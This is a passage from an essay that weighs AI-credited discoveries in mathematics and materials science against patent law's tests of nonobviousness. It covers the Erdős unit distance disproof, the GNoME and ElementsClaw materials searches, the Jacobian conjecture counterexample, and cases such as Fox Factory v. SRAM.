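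Noga Alon writes there that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that many excellent researchers "tried and failed". If each of them had made an independent attempt, the formula would give an enormous weight. But the other comments suggest that almost all of them were trying to prove a false statement. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős consistently believed it and decades passed without a better construction. W. T. Gowers had given the problem a little thought but never considered looking for a counterexample. The conjecture would imply another one, about distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had largely proved, and he took this as a sign that both were true.

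Published results also supported the conjecture. Mathematicians had studied other ways of measuring distance in the plane and proved that the conjecture holds for most of them.

### An idea from algebraic number theory

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. In an unbounded grid, a circle of radius √65 around any point passes through 16 others, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight points when the signs and order of its terms are varied. Dividing every coordinate by √65 makes those distances equal to 1. Multiplying 65 by more primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 puts more points on the circle, but the circle also grows and needs a larger grid, so the gain in the exponent shrinks.

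OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of algebraic number fields whose degree grows without limit. These fields extend the ordinary fractions with solutions of polynomial equations. In suitable fields, one ordinary prime splits into more and more factors as the degree rises, which gives a rapidly growing supply of numbers with absolute value 1. Adding one of these to a point moves it by exactly one unit. If *f* is half the degree, the shorter proof gives at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f*/2 unit distances, with *B* greater than *A*. Because log *B*/log *A* does not depend on *f*, the exponent relating unit distances to points stays above 1 as *f* grows.

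For this to work, the discriminant and the class number, which usually grow with the degree, must not grow too fast. Number theorists had known since the 1960s, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, how to build infinite towers of fields that meet this condition. Others had already used these towers for error-correcting codes and sphere packing. By Duffy's test, then, the necessary component had been available for about sixty years.

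Will Sawin explains why a specialist could have come close and still given up. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix some other number field and take larger and larger sets of points in it, but Sawin's calculation shows that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried it would see no reason to think that the choice of field mattered, or to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, who joined OpenAI that July, had looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary", since such constructions take a great deal of time and often fail.

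Bloom lists four conditions that the same good mathematician had to meet: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove it, believing in other number fields enough to explore them, and knowing enough class field theory to see that existing theorems would finish the job. If, for illustration, each condition independently held for one in five of the people who worked on the problem, *p* would be (1/5)⁴, or 0.0016. The failure of a hundred such people would then have a weight of only 1.2, and that of a thousand a weight of about 5. The conditions are probably harder to meet together than this assumes, because few experts in combinatorial geometry also know class field theory.

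### What mathematicians did with it

The model's proof was correct, but it controlled the splitting of several primes at once. After reading it, Sawin saw that one prime was enough. The shorter proof gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, a tiny improvement on Erdős. According to OpenAI, Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014. A follow-up paper, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), appeared the same month.

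Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that any set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the question for whole numbers remains open. Sawin has explained why the method faces serious obstacles on the distinct distances problem and on unit distances in three dimensions. Bloom calls the advance in understanding moderate because the proof shows that number theory matters more than anyone suspected but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

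### Two shorter solutions

The history of Problem 1196 shows a shared approach more clearly, because the people who used it came close. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over the members *a* of a primitive set never exceeds a fixed limit. In 1968 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked whether the sum is at most about 1 when every member is large.

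Earlier work followed Erdős's original method, which attaches to each *a* those multiples *ab* in which *b* has no prime factor smaller than the largest prime factor of *a*. These families don't overlap, so the fractions of the whole numbers they occupy add up to at most 1. But converting those fractions back into the original sum multiplies this bound by about 1.78. Ingenious work by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had lowered the bound for large members to about 1.40.

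The solution that Liam Price obtained from a language model avoids the conversion. It uses a random walk that starts from a huge number and repeatedly divides the current number *m* by one of its prime power divisors *q*, chosen with probability log(the prime in *q*)/log *m*. From 12 the choices are 2, 3 and 4, with probabilities of 28%, 44% and 28%. The probabilities always add up to 1, by an identity taught in a first course on analytic number theory. Each number the walk visits divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can hit a primitive set at most once. With the right starting point, the chance of passing through a large *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), so these values add up to at most about 1 over the set, which answers the question. Price, Kevin Barreto, Lichtman, Terence Tao and others published the result together in May 2026.

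Problem 119 concerns an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. Let *M*ₙ be the largest possible product of the distances from a single point on the circle to the first *n* points of the sequence. In 1991 József Beck proved in a 44-page paper that, for every such sequence, *M*ₙ is greater than *n*^*c* for infinitely many *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number. Erdős had also asked a stronger question, whether *M*₁ + … + *M*ₙ always exceeds *n*^(1 + *c*). A positive answer would imply Beck's theorem, because if the sum is that large, the average term exceeds *n*^*c*, and so at least one term does too. The solution credited to AI settles the stronger question with a standard one-page argument.

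Beck's paper is not a failure under the rule in *Symbol Technologies*, because he proved what he set out to prove and nothing in the theorem shows that he attempted the stronger statement. Even if it counted as one, a single attempt at *p* = 0.2 has a weight of 1.25. The one-page proof is also direct evidence that a routine solution existed, which the formula can only estimate. Hindsight can make any short proof look routine, so this evidence needs caution, but a standard technique applied to a standard kind of problem leaves little room for a new idea. The walk in Problem 1196 is a closer call, because its ingredients are equally familiar but people who knew them well had worked on the problem without combining them.

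### Does removing a blind spot count?

The case against giving much credit starts with Melanie Matchett Wood's comment on the unit distance result. She believes the mathematicians who examined the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier and spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the proof. Patent law's imaginary practitioner is rather like that group, since it knows all the relevant prior art.

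Gowers's group at Cambridge thinks of a proof's difficulty as roughly the length of the shortest string of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Here the hints would begin with "look for a counterexample", move on to generalising Erdős's construction, and include Sawin's suggestion of number fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers suspects that the string is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof. On this view, the failures are evidence of a bad habit in the field rather than of a difficult proof.

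The case for credit is that "look for a counterexample" is most of what the experts lacked. Wood's imagined group has already received that hint, and she adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble the group. Under *KSR*, the question is also whether there was a reason to combine the known elements. Gowers also counts an unexpected hint as worth more than its length. If experts had put the chance that the conjecture was false at one in 16, that hint would be worth four bits of information, although choosing between "prove" and "disprove" takes only one.

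Patent law even counts shared discouragement in the inventor's favour. Prior art "teaches away" from an invention when it would discourage a skilled person from taking the inventor's route, as the literature on batteries did in *Adams*. So the belief that reduces the statistical weight of the failures can strengthen the legal case for nonobviousness. The two are compatible because the formula measures whether the solution needed a new idea, while nonobviousness depends on whether a skilled person would have been likely to take that route.

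It is less clear how strongly the literature taught away from the unit distance result. The Federal Circuit has held that merely preferring an alternative is not enough (*In re Fulton*, 2004), and a conjecture states an expectation without reporting that something fails. Erdős offered his prize, eventually $500, for a proof or a disproof, and he warned that the upper bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true. The results on other kinds of distance left the ordinary kind open. Sawin's calculation is much better evidence of teaching away, since a specialist who tried the obvious generalisation would have found that it gained nothing. The earlier papers on Problem 1196 offered a different route that kept producing partial results, but they did not discourage the short one. This is a weaker and perhaps more common kind of teaching away.

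A result of this kind should count as new and nonobvious, but a long list of earlier failures does not justify the common inference that the solution must contain an idea the field lacked.

### Eleven problems compared

If AI systems often succeed by ignoring a field's habits, their papers should draw on other fields more than human papers do. In September 2026, Ding tested this and five other differences in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*. The study covers 11 problems on which AI systems reported a solution, a disproof or substantial progress, including the unit distance conjecture and Erdős Problem 728. Ding matched each AI account with up to five human papers on the same problem, choosing those closest to it in length, for a total of 58 human papers. Text classifiers trained on separate sets of papers then scored each document on the six qualities.

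| Quality of the text | AI minus human, in human standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later work | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

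All six differences kept the same direction when Ding removed the problems one at a time. The extra links between fields fit the account of the unit distance result, although the classifier for those links was the least accurate of the six.

The comparison is imbalanced because AI accounts were selected for reporting success or major progress, while many of the human papers on the same problems necessarily fell short of it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between solutions and earlier attempts rather than between AI and human authors. Complete AI texts were available for only five problems, so the comparison used structured summaries for the rest. Ding also stresses that the scores describe how people and companies present results, which may differ from how a person or a model reached them.

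Human papers score clearly higher on explaining their method, admitting where it breaks down and naming the next question. These qualities make failures useful as evidence, since they let a later reader see what the author tried and why the attempt stopped. Wood raises a similar concern about the AI system's own attempts, because the announcement of a correct proof leaves out the times when AI claimed to have one and was wrong.

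## Unexpected results: what experts predicted beforehand

In addition to specialists' failed attempts, courts look at what specialists expected, as they did with Adams's battery. An inventor who relies on unexpected results therefore needs both a measurement and a prediction to compare it with. In disputes over AI results, one of the two is often missing.

### The legal test

Almost any change to a material alters its properties a little, so USPTO's *716.02 Allegations of Unexpected Results* (2012), from an older edition of the examiners' manual, tells examiners to ask whether the difference is "really unexpected".

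Results must be unexpected compared with the closest prior art. In *In re Baxter Travenol* (1991), the applicant had found that DEHP, a plasticiser in its blood bags, kept stored red cells from bursting. The Federal Circuit was not persuaded, because an earlier article had already described a bag containing DEHP, and that bag protected the cells too, even if nobody had noticed.

When an improvement is large, an applicant may need little evidence that it was unexpected. In *In re Soni* (1995), the applicant's conductive plastics had longer molecules than earlier ones and about fifty times the tensile strength. Similar compositions usually have similar properties, and the Patent Office had no evidence that this improvement was expected, so the court accepted the applicant's statement that it was not.

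An unexpected result is not always enough to show that an invention was nonobvious. In *Galderma v. Tolmar* (2013), the patents covered an acne gel with 0.3% of the drug adapalene. A 0.1% gel was already on sale, and older patents described a range that included 0.3%. According to Justia's case summary, *Galderma Labs, L.P. v. Tolmar, Inc., No. 13-1034 (Fed. Cir. 2013)* (2013), a skilled person would have expected tripling the dose to cause clearly more side effects, but it did not. The majority agreed that this was unexpected but concluded that the lack of an increase was "only a difference in degree", as quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Judge Pauline Newman strongly dissented from the way the majority shifted the burden of producing evidence to the patent owner, according to Barnes (2013) in *Galderma Labs., L.P. et al. v. Tolmar, Inc., No. 2013-1034 (Fed. Cir.)*.

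Two years later the same court upheld Allergan's patents on a glaucoma eye drop, a case that Foley & Lardner's *lumigan patents upheld by unexpected results* (2015) discusses. Allergan had cut the drug to a third of its earlier concentration and quadrupled the preservative. Specialists thought the extra preservative would not help the drug enter the eye, but it did, and the judges regarded this as a difference in kind. BlueIron's *§716.02 Allegations of Unexpected Results* quotes the court's 2023 explanation in *UCB v. Actavis* that such a difference, a new property unlike the known one, is more persuasive than a predictable result "to an unexpected extent".

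The evidence must also be as broad as the claim. In *In re Peterson* (2003), the applicants claimed nickel alloys with about 1 to 3% rhenium. They showed that 2% made the alloy stronger, but this did not prove anything unexpected about the rest of the range. The differences must also have "both statistical and practical significance," according to the manual's text on BlueIron's site.

### GNoME and the difference between a prediction and a result

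*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has lower energy. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by altering known crystals, and used neural networks to pick the promising ones. They then calculated the energies of these with standard quantum-mechanical methods, retrained the networks on the results and repeated the process six times. The share of chosen structures that passed the stability calculation rose from less than 6% to over 80%.

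The team reported 2.2 million structures that were stable against previously known materials, of which 381,000 remained stable once the team also compared them with one another. Merchant and colleagues wrote that many of the 2.2 million had "escaped previous human chemical intuition". This is a claim of surprise, but no measurement supports it for nearly all of the crystals. Chemists had independently made 736 of them, about 0.2% of the 381,000. That is good evidence that the method is accurate, but not that the structures were beyond chemists' intuition, since chemists had reached these 736 on their own.

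In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of entries that were at once novel, credible and useful.

- *Novelty.* They drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the database of stable structures, and found the structure of every one in the catalogue of known crystals. Usually the GNoME version differed only because it had put similar metals, such as zirconium and hafnium, in separate positions, the problem that also affected the A-Lab.
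- *Credibility.* One entry, TbSmF₃₀, contains whole molecules of fluorine gas inside a solid, which no known fluoride does. The four commonest symmetry types, about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one such type is among the 24 commonest in real crystals.
- *Usefulness.* More than 41,000 entries, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium.

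Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structural types among the stable crystals, so at least 12% of the entries should have one. Ten is a small sample, though, and at that rate ten random draws would miss all of these entries about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). The stronger argument is that artificial ordering could have created many of the new types.

A calculated property cannot count as an unexpected result, as TbSmF₃₀ shows. The entry contradicts what fluoride chemists expect, but until someone tries to make the compound, there are only two conflicting predictions. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a test in which AI models search for heat-conducting insulators for computer chips, separates calculation from synthesis. All seven models found new materials by calculation, with the best averaging four per run, but only one candidate had a plausible route to synthesis.

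### ElementsClaw's four superconductors

In July 2026 Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, announced ElementsClaw, an AI agent that looks for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?* (Chang, 2026) reports the company's statement that the agent had found four previously unknown compounds, which experiments later verified.

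In *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, Li, Rong and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on 125 million atomic structures to estimate critical temperatures for about 72,000 known materials. A language model then looked up the 1,524 with estimates above 4 K. The team checked its findings by hand and sorted the materials into 158 confirmed superconductors, 385 that earlier researchers had ruled out and 981 whose status was unsettled. They trained a classifier on the first two groups. The system later screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 GPU-hours and picked 68,000 candidates.

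The four announced compounds were arrived at in different ways. All contain rhenium, a heavy metal, and three have formulas that fit the pattern of ZrRe₂, a known compound with two rhenium atoms for each zirconium atom.

| Compound | Route | Critical temperature | Compared with ZrRe₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Search for relatives of compounds already tested | 6.5 K | scandium replaces 1/4 of the zirconium |
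| HfZrRe₄ | Generated from scratch | 5.9 K | hafnium replaces 1/2 of the zirconium |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | In GNoME's list, with what the system judged the wrong structure | 3.5 K | vanadium replaces 1/8 of the rhenium |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | In a database of crystals, with no record of superconductivity | 2.5 K | different pattern |

A specialist would have started a forecast from ZrRe₂. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had measured its magnetic transition at 6.16 K in *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2*. Shifeng Jin, a physicist on that paper, is also a corresponding author of the ElementsClaw paper. HfRe₂, which has hafnium in place of zirconium, is also a known superconductor.

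HfZrRe₄ would have surprised such a specialist least. Hafnium and zirconium are nearly interchangeable, so the specialist would expect a half-and-half mixture of two similar superconductors to be another similar superconductor. The team also made versions with one-quarter and three-quarters hafnium. As the hafnium content rises from zero in pure ZrRe₂, the superconducting transition temperature falls only gently, from about 6.2 K to 5.9, 5.9 and 5.7 K.

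Zr₃ScRe₈ has the highest transition temperature of the four, 0.3 K above that of ZrRe₂, and under *Galderma* that would be a difference in degree. The model had predicted more than 9 K for Zr₃ScRe₈. Zr₄VRe₇ is more interesting for its structure, since the team's X-ray data supported the agent's hexagonal arrangement over the one in GNoME's list. But ZrRe₂ is also hexagonal, though its exact symmetry differs, and a chemist who noticed the similar formula might have guessed a hexagonal structure.

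Hf₂₁Re₂₅ is the strongest candidate for an unexpected result because its composition lies outside the familiar pattern. But the case is weak, since other hafnium–rhenium compounds superconduct and Li and colleagues say that Hf₂₁Re₂₅ is not a high-performance discovery. Searching a database is still a respectable way to find a material. Cheetham and Seshadri conclude from an earlier study of materials breakthroughs, including high-temperature superconductors, that most came from exploring known compounds.

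The model's forecast was furthest off for Zr₂VRe₃, in which vanadium replaces a quarter of the rhenium. The model predicted a superconducting transition at 11.07 K, but the team made the compound and found no superconductivity in the bulk of the sample, which they attributed to magnetic vanadium atoms. Replacing an eighth of the rhenium had already lowered the transition temperature from 6.2 to 3.5 K, and a straight line through those two figures gives about 0.8 K for a quarter. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, but this one would have been much closer than the model's.

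According to the Chinese news report *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026), the system predicts critical temperatures to within 1 K on average when compared with other calculations. Its prediction for Hf₂₁Re₂₅ was off by 4.4 K.

The usual example of a difference in kind in this field is the copper oxide in which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity near 30 K in 1986. The previous record was about 23 K, and most specialists were studying metals.

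### Surprise and the size of the search

A large search will turn up some extreme results by chance. Suppose specialists expect the critical temperatures of a family of alloys to follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 5 K and a standard deviation of 1 K. An alloy at 8 K is then three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance *p* that a given alloy reaches it is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. If a laboratory tests *N* alloys, the chance that at least one reaches 8 K is

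1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Alloys tested | Chance that at least one reaches 8 K | Temperature the best must reach to be as surprising as one alloy at 8 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 8.0 K |
| 10 | 1.3% | 8.6 K |
| 100 | 13% | 9.2 K |
| 1,000 | 74% | 9.7 K |

An 8 K alloy would be remarkable if a chemist had named it in advance and unremarkable as the best of a thousand.

The right *N* depends on the claim. For a claim about predicted temperatures, it is the number of crystals the model screened, 2.4 million in ElementsClaw's case. For a claim about measured temperatures, it is the number of samples the laboratory made, because a model with no real knowledge would be picking samples at random. Li and colleagues report making seven compounds they expected to superconduct, plus one they expected to fall apart, which it did. Laboratories don't always report the samples that failed, so readers often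 cannot tell what *N* was.

Ranking materials by forecast pushes overestimates to the top. One of the paper's tables ranks 66 known superconductors by the temperature the model forecast. The sixteen highest forecasts average 18.7 K, but the measured temperatures of the same sixteen average 8.1 K, and all sixteen forecasts were too high. The most exciting of 68,000 candidates should be expected to fall short of their forecasts for the same reason.

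Six of the seven samples superconducted, although in the weakest only about 3% of the volume expelled a magnetic field, compared with 1% or less in the sample that failed. About 29% of the materials that the team had checked in the literature were superconductors. At that rate, seven samples would include six or more successes 0.3% of the time. But most of these samples were chemically close to ZrRe₂, HfRe₂ and several related compounds already known to superconduct. If a specialist choosing among such materials would succeed 90% of the time, six or more successes would occur in 85% of runs. Nearly all of the apparent surprise therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which is why *Baxter* requires comparison with the closest prior art.

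Patent law does not correct for the number of candidates tested, because it ignores how an inventor arrived at an invention. A chemist who tests a thousand compounds and finds one with an unexpected property can rely on that property. Under *KSR*, a large number of options helps the inventor, since it makes any one choice less obvious. These rules are consistent because a court asks whether others would have arrived at this compound. A referee judging an AI system usually wants to know whether it predicted better than chance or better than a chemist, and the answer depends heavily on how many attempts it made.

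### Two views of AI in materials science

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, told a forum in late 2026 that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years, but that he had seen no major breakthrough and many people were still exploring new models (詹, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily). Jürgen Caro, a chemist in Hanover, said chemists already have more than 100,000 metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, and need ways to keep these stable in damp or impure conditions more than they need another 100,000.

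Others quoted in the same article are enthusiastic. Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, expects AI to rebuild the way people develop materials, although he concedes that the field has generally missed its decade-old target of halving development time and cost. A professor at Northwestern University estimated that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years.

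The most concrete favourable case comes from Haozhe Wang's laboratory at Duke University. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) reports that students trying to grow a two-dimensional semiconductor kept saying they needed several more months of trials. A system that combined published recipes with the laboratory's actual equipment then suggested growth conditions, and the crystals grew on the first run. The students' estimate was a real forecast by practitioners, and it was wrong. But Wang recounted it after the success, and the group was surprised by how quickly they grew the crystals, not by the material itself.

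The two camps are mostly judging different things, since the enthusiasts cite speed and Novoselov is looking for results. His own work sets a demanding standard. *诺奖得主安德烈·海姆：AI不会自动创造新知识* (涂, 2026) reports that the single layer of carbon he and Andre Geim peeled off graphite with sticky tape in 2004 overturned the accepted view that a strictly two-dimensional crystal could not be stable under ordinary conditions. Tape and graphite were very familiar prior art, so nearly all the evidence for nonobviousness is in the failed prediction. Nothing reported from GNoME, MatterGen or ElementsClaw has contradicted a belief that specialists held so firmly. Geim takes a middle position, saying that AI will not create new knowledge by itself but has changed how he does research.

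### The Jacobian conjecture

In mathematics, a surprising result is one that overturns what specialists believed. The clearest candidate of 2026 concerns a conjecture that Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939 about polynomial maps. A polynomial map turns one list of *n* numbers into another, using a polynomial for each new number. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, the map can be undone locally. Keller asked whether a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. With one variable the answer is yes, because a curve of constant slope is a straight line. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, describes the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

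On 19 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on X that it is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he had used Claude Fable 5, then one of the company's newest models. His counterexample, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes out, sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
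*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but substitution confirms that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map within a day in Isabelle, a proof-checking system similar to Lean, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

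Mathematicians soon understood the result. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) recounts that Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and that Speyer explained them geometrically three days later, using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao then extended the construction to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case remains open.

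It is harder to say what specialists had expected. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, wondered whether most mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture or disprove it. He asked Claude, which replied that no counterexample existed. Smithsonian Magazine's article defines a conjecture as an idea that mathematicians believe to be true, but this general definition doesn't show how many specialists believed this one.

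Evidence of what mathematicians expected is mixed. They had published many faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, so many must have believed it. They had also proved it for polynomials of degree two, and for two variables up to degree 100. But Sergey Pinchuk had refuted a closely related statement about real numbers in 1994, and Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, called a 1997 survey "To believe or not to believe". Specialists' comments on the unit distance conjecture were less divided, though they too came only after the result.

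The size of the counterexample may be the more surprising part. It has three variables and degree seven, and no coefficient larger than 12 after expansion. Even someone who had doubted the conjecture for decades could have expected any counterexample to be enormous. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) has since shown how one might find a counterexample by elementary means, but he did so after a colleague had sent him Alpöge's. His paper is therefore useful evidence of how short the path is, but little evidence of what he or anyone else would have predicted in June.

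The number of attempts matters too. If specialists accurately gave each of 100 famous conjectures a 5% chance of being false, and AI systems could find every counterexample that exists, the systems would refute about five of the conjectures. The chance of at least one refutation would be 99.4%. Each refutation would shock the people who had worked on that conjecture, even though the specialists' forecasts were accurate.

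### Collecting forecasts in advance

Courts seldom have a dated record of what specialists expected. Under *Soni*, the inventor's own statement can be enough to show that a result was unexpected, and expert witnesses usually testify years later, when the result is already known. Research groups could create a dated record with little effort. Before measuring a sample, a laboratory could write down the exact claim and the nearest known material, and send both to a few specialists outside the team. Each specialist would separately give a probability or a range, and a third party would keep the dated answers until the result was released.

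Surprise can then be measured as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability specialists gave to a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. A result they gave an even chance scores one bit. Subtracting log₂ *N* roughly corrects for *N* attempts. The 8 K alloy in the example above scores 9.5 bits if a chemist named it in advance, 2.9 if it was the best of a hundred attempts, and zero if it was the best of a thousand.

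Mathematicians would need an extra precaution, because asking an expert whether a conjecture might have a counterexample is a hint. A survey could ask about a hundred conjectures at once, without revealing which ones anyone was working on.

For superconductors, a record of predictions already exists. Li and colleagues published a list of 53 candidates from known databases that nobody had reported as superconductors, with a predicted temperature and a confidence score for each. If the scores are read as probabilities, about 46 of the candidates should superconduct. That is probably too optimistic, because the team describes the classifier's test set as held out from training, yet it contains 155 of their 158 confirmed superconductors, which would have left only three for training. The team has reported results for two of the 53 candidates, both with a score of 0.986. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ superconducted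 and Zr₂VRe₃ did not.

A column of human forecasts is missing, and experts would disagree about some of the candidates. Five combine rhenium with a magnetic rare-earth metal such as terbium or neodymium. The model gives them scores from 0.83 to 0.97 and predicts critical temperatures of 6.7 to 8.6 K. Magnetic atoms usually suppress superconductivity, as the team believes they did in Zr₂VRe₃, so many physicists would probably predict that none of the five superconducts. If they wrote that down now and TbRe₂ then superconducted at 8.6 K, their predictions would show that the result was unexpected, even if people later found a way to explain it.

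## Nexus: tying the evidence to what the AI contributed

Suppose a laboratory made TbRe₂ and measured a superconducting transition at 8.6 K, contrary to the physicists' forecasts. A referee would still want to know whether TbRe₂ caused the transition. If a trace of some known superconductor in the sample caused it, the result would be surprising but would not be evidence about TbRe₂. Patent courts guard against this kind of misattribution by requiring a nexus between the evidence and the claimed invention.

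### The bicycle chainring

The leading modern case is the Federal Circuit's *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Sram, LLC* (2019). SRAM, a maker of bicycle parts, owned a patent on a chainring, the toothed disc that a cyclist turns with the pedals. On rough ground, the chain can jump off this disc. The patented chainring's teeth alternated between narrow and wide, to match the gaps in the chain, and sat slightly off centre. FOX Factory found two older documents that together contained both features. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board agreed that a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them, but upheld the patent because of the evidence about SRAM's X-Sync chainrings, which included sales and praise from the trade.

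The appeals court sent the case back because the board had presumed a nexus too readily. A patent owner, who carries the burden of proof, can establish one in either of two ways:

- The owner shows that the evidence concerns a specific product, and that this product embodies the claimed features and is "coextensive" with them, meaning that it is essentially the claimed invention. The court then presumes a nexus, and the challenger may rebut it.
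- If the product has other significant features, the owner must prove that the evidence is the "direct result of the unique characteristics of the claimed invention".

Few products match a patent claim perfectly, so the judges treated the match as a matter of degree. Trivial extra features do not defeat the presumption of nexus, but the presumption does not apply when the invention is only one component of a successful machine.

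SRAM lost on this point because of its own earlier arguments. The wide teeth on its X-Sync chainrings filled more than 80% of the space in the chain link, a feature that the claims in dispute did not mention. SRAM had claimed that feature in another patent and, when defending that patent, had called it "critical" and part of the "heart" of the invention, so it could hardly treat it as insignificant here. SRAM now had to show that the evidence came from the combination of alternating and offset teeth, not from either feature alone or from anything unclaimed (quoted in Crouch 2019, on the blog Patently-O). Crouch finds the court's reading of its earlier cases "suspect", because some patent owners had benefited from a nexus even though their products used several patents.

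### Known elements, and licences

A challenger can also argue that whatever made the product successful was already in the prior art. *Objective Indicia* (Freeman, Irving and Lewis, 2021) explains why that argument failed in *Chemours v. Daikin* (2021), a case about a polymer for insulating cables. The board had found all but one of the claimed features in a single earlier document and the last one in another, and concluded that there was no nexus. The judges disagreed because the invention was a combination of three interdependent properties, and on the board's reasoning a nexus "could never exist" for a new combination of known elements. Similarly, listing the known ingredients of an AI system's proof does not show that people admired the proof for those ingredients rather than for their combination.

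Patent licences need less proof of nexus than product sales do. In *Ancora v. Roku* (2025), the patent covered a way of checking software licences with a program stored in the computer's BIOS, the code that starts the machine. Ancora relied on two patent licences it had granted to settle lawsuits, and on praise in a press release and in an agreement with a company whose products used the patent. The court found that the board had demanded too much proof for the licences. The National Law Review's *When It Comes to Objective Criteria of Nonobviousness, Nexus Is Looser* (2025) explains that a product may sell because of unclaimed features, whereas a licence concerns the patent itself. The praise did not establish nexus because it was about the patent in general, not the challenged claims.

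People also take licences to avoid the cost of a trial, so the size and timing of a payment affect how strong it is as evidence. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries June 25, 2025* (2025), the settlements came after four years of litigation, one of them a day before trial. A defendant who pays a large sum that late has already spent much of what a settlement would save, so the payment is better evidence that the defendant took the patent seriously.

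### A cooling system for outdoor screens

The Federal Circuit's *Manufacturing Resources International, Inc. v. Squires*, a nonprecedential decision of 31 March 2026, shows that a long list of evidence can carry almost no weight. Manufacturing Resources International (MRI) had patented a cooling system for electronic displays, especially large ones in direct sun. A plate behind the screen narrows the air space, so a fan drives air quickly across the back of the screen. Samsung asked the board to cancel the claims, and the board found the plate in each of two earlier documents. MRI replied with six kinds of circumstantial evidence.

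| Evidence | What MRI relied on | Why it received little or no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | The industry had wanted large outdoor displays that shed heat well | No nexus shown |
| Failure of others | Samsung had tried, with flawed designs that sold badly | No nexus shown |
| Praise | A Samsung employee called MRI's achievements "impressive and unique" | Too vague to connect with the claimed features |
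| Licences | Others in the industry had licensed the patents | No nexus shown |
| Copying | Samsung took apart a display that used the invention | Samsung had finished its own design before then |
| Commercial success | Samsung's allegedly infringing displays sold well at once | The displays had other features, above all the screens themselves |

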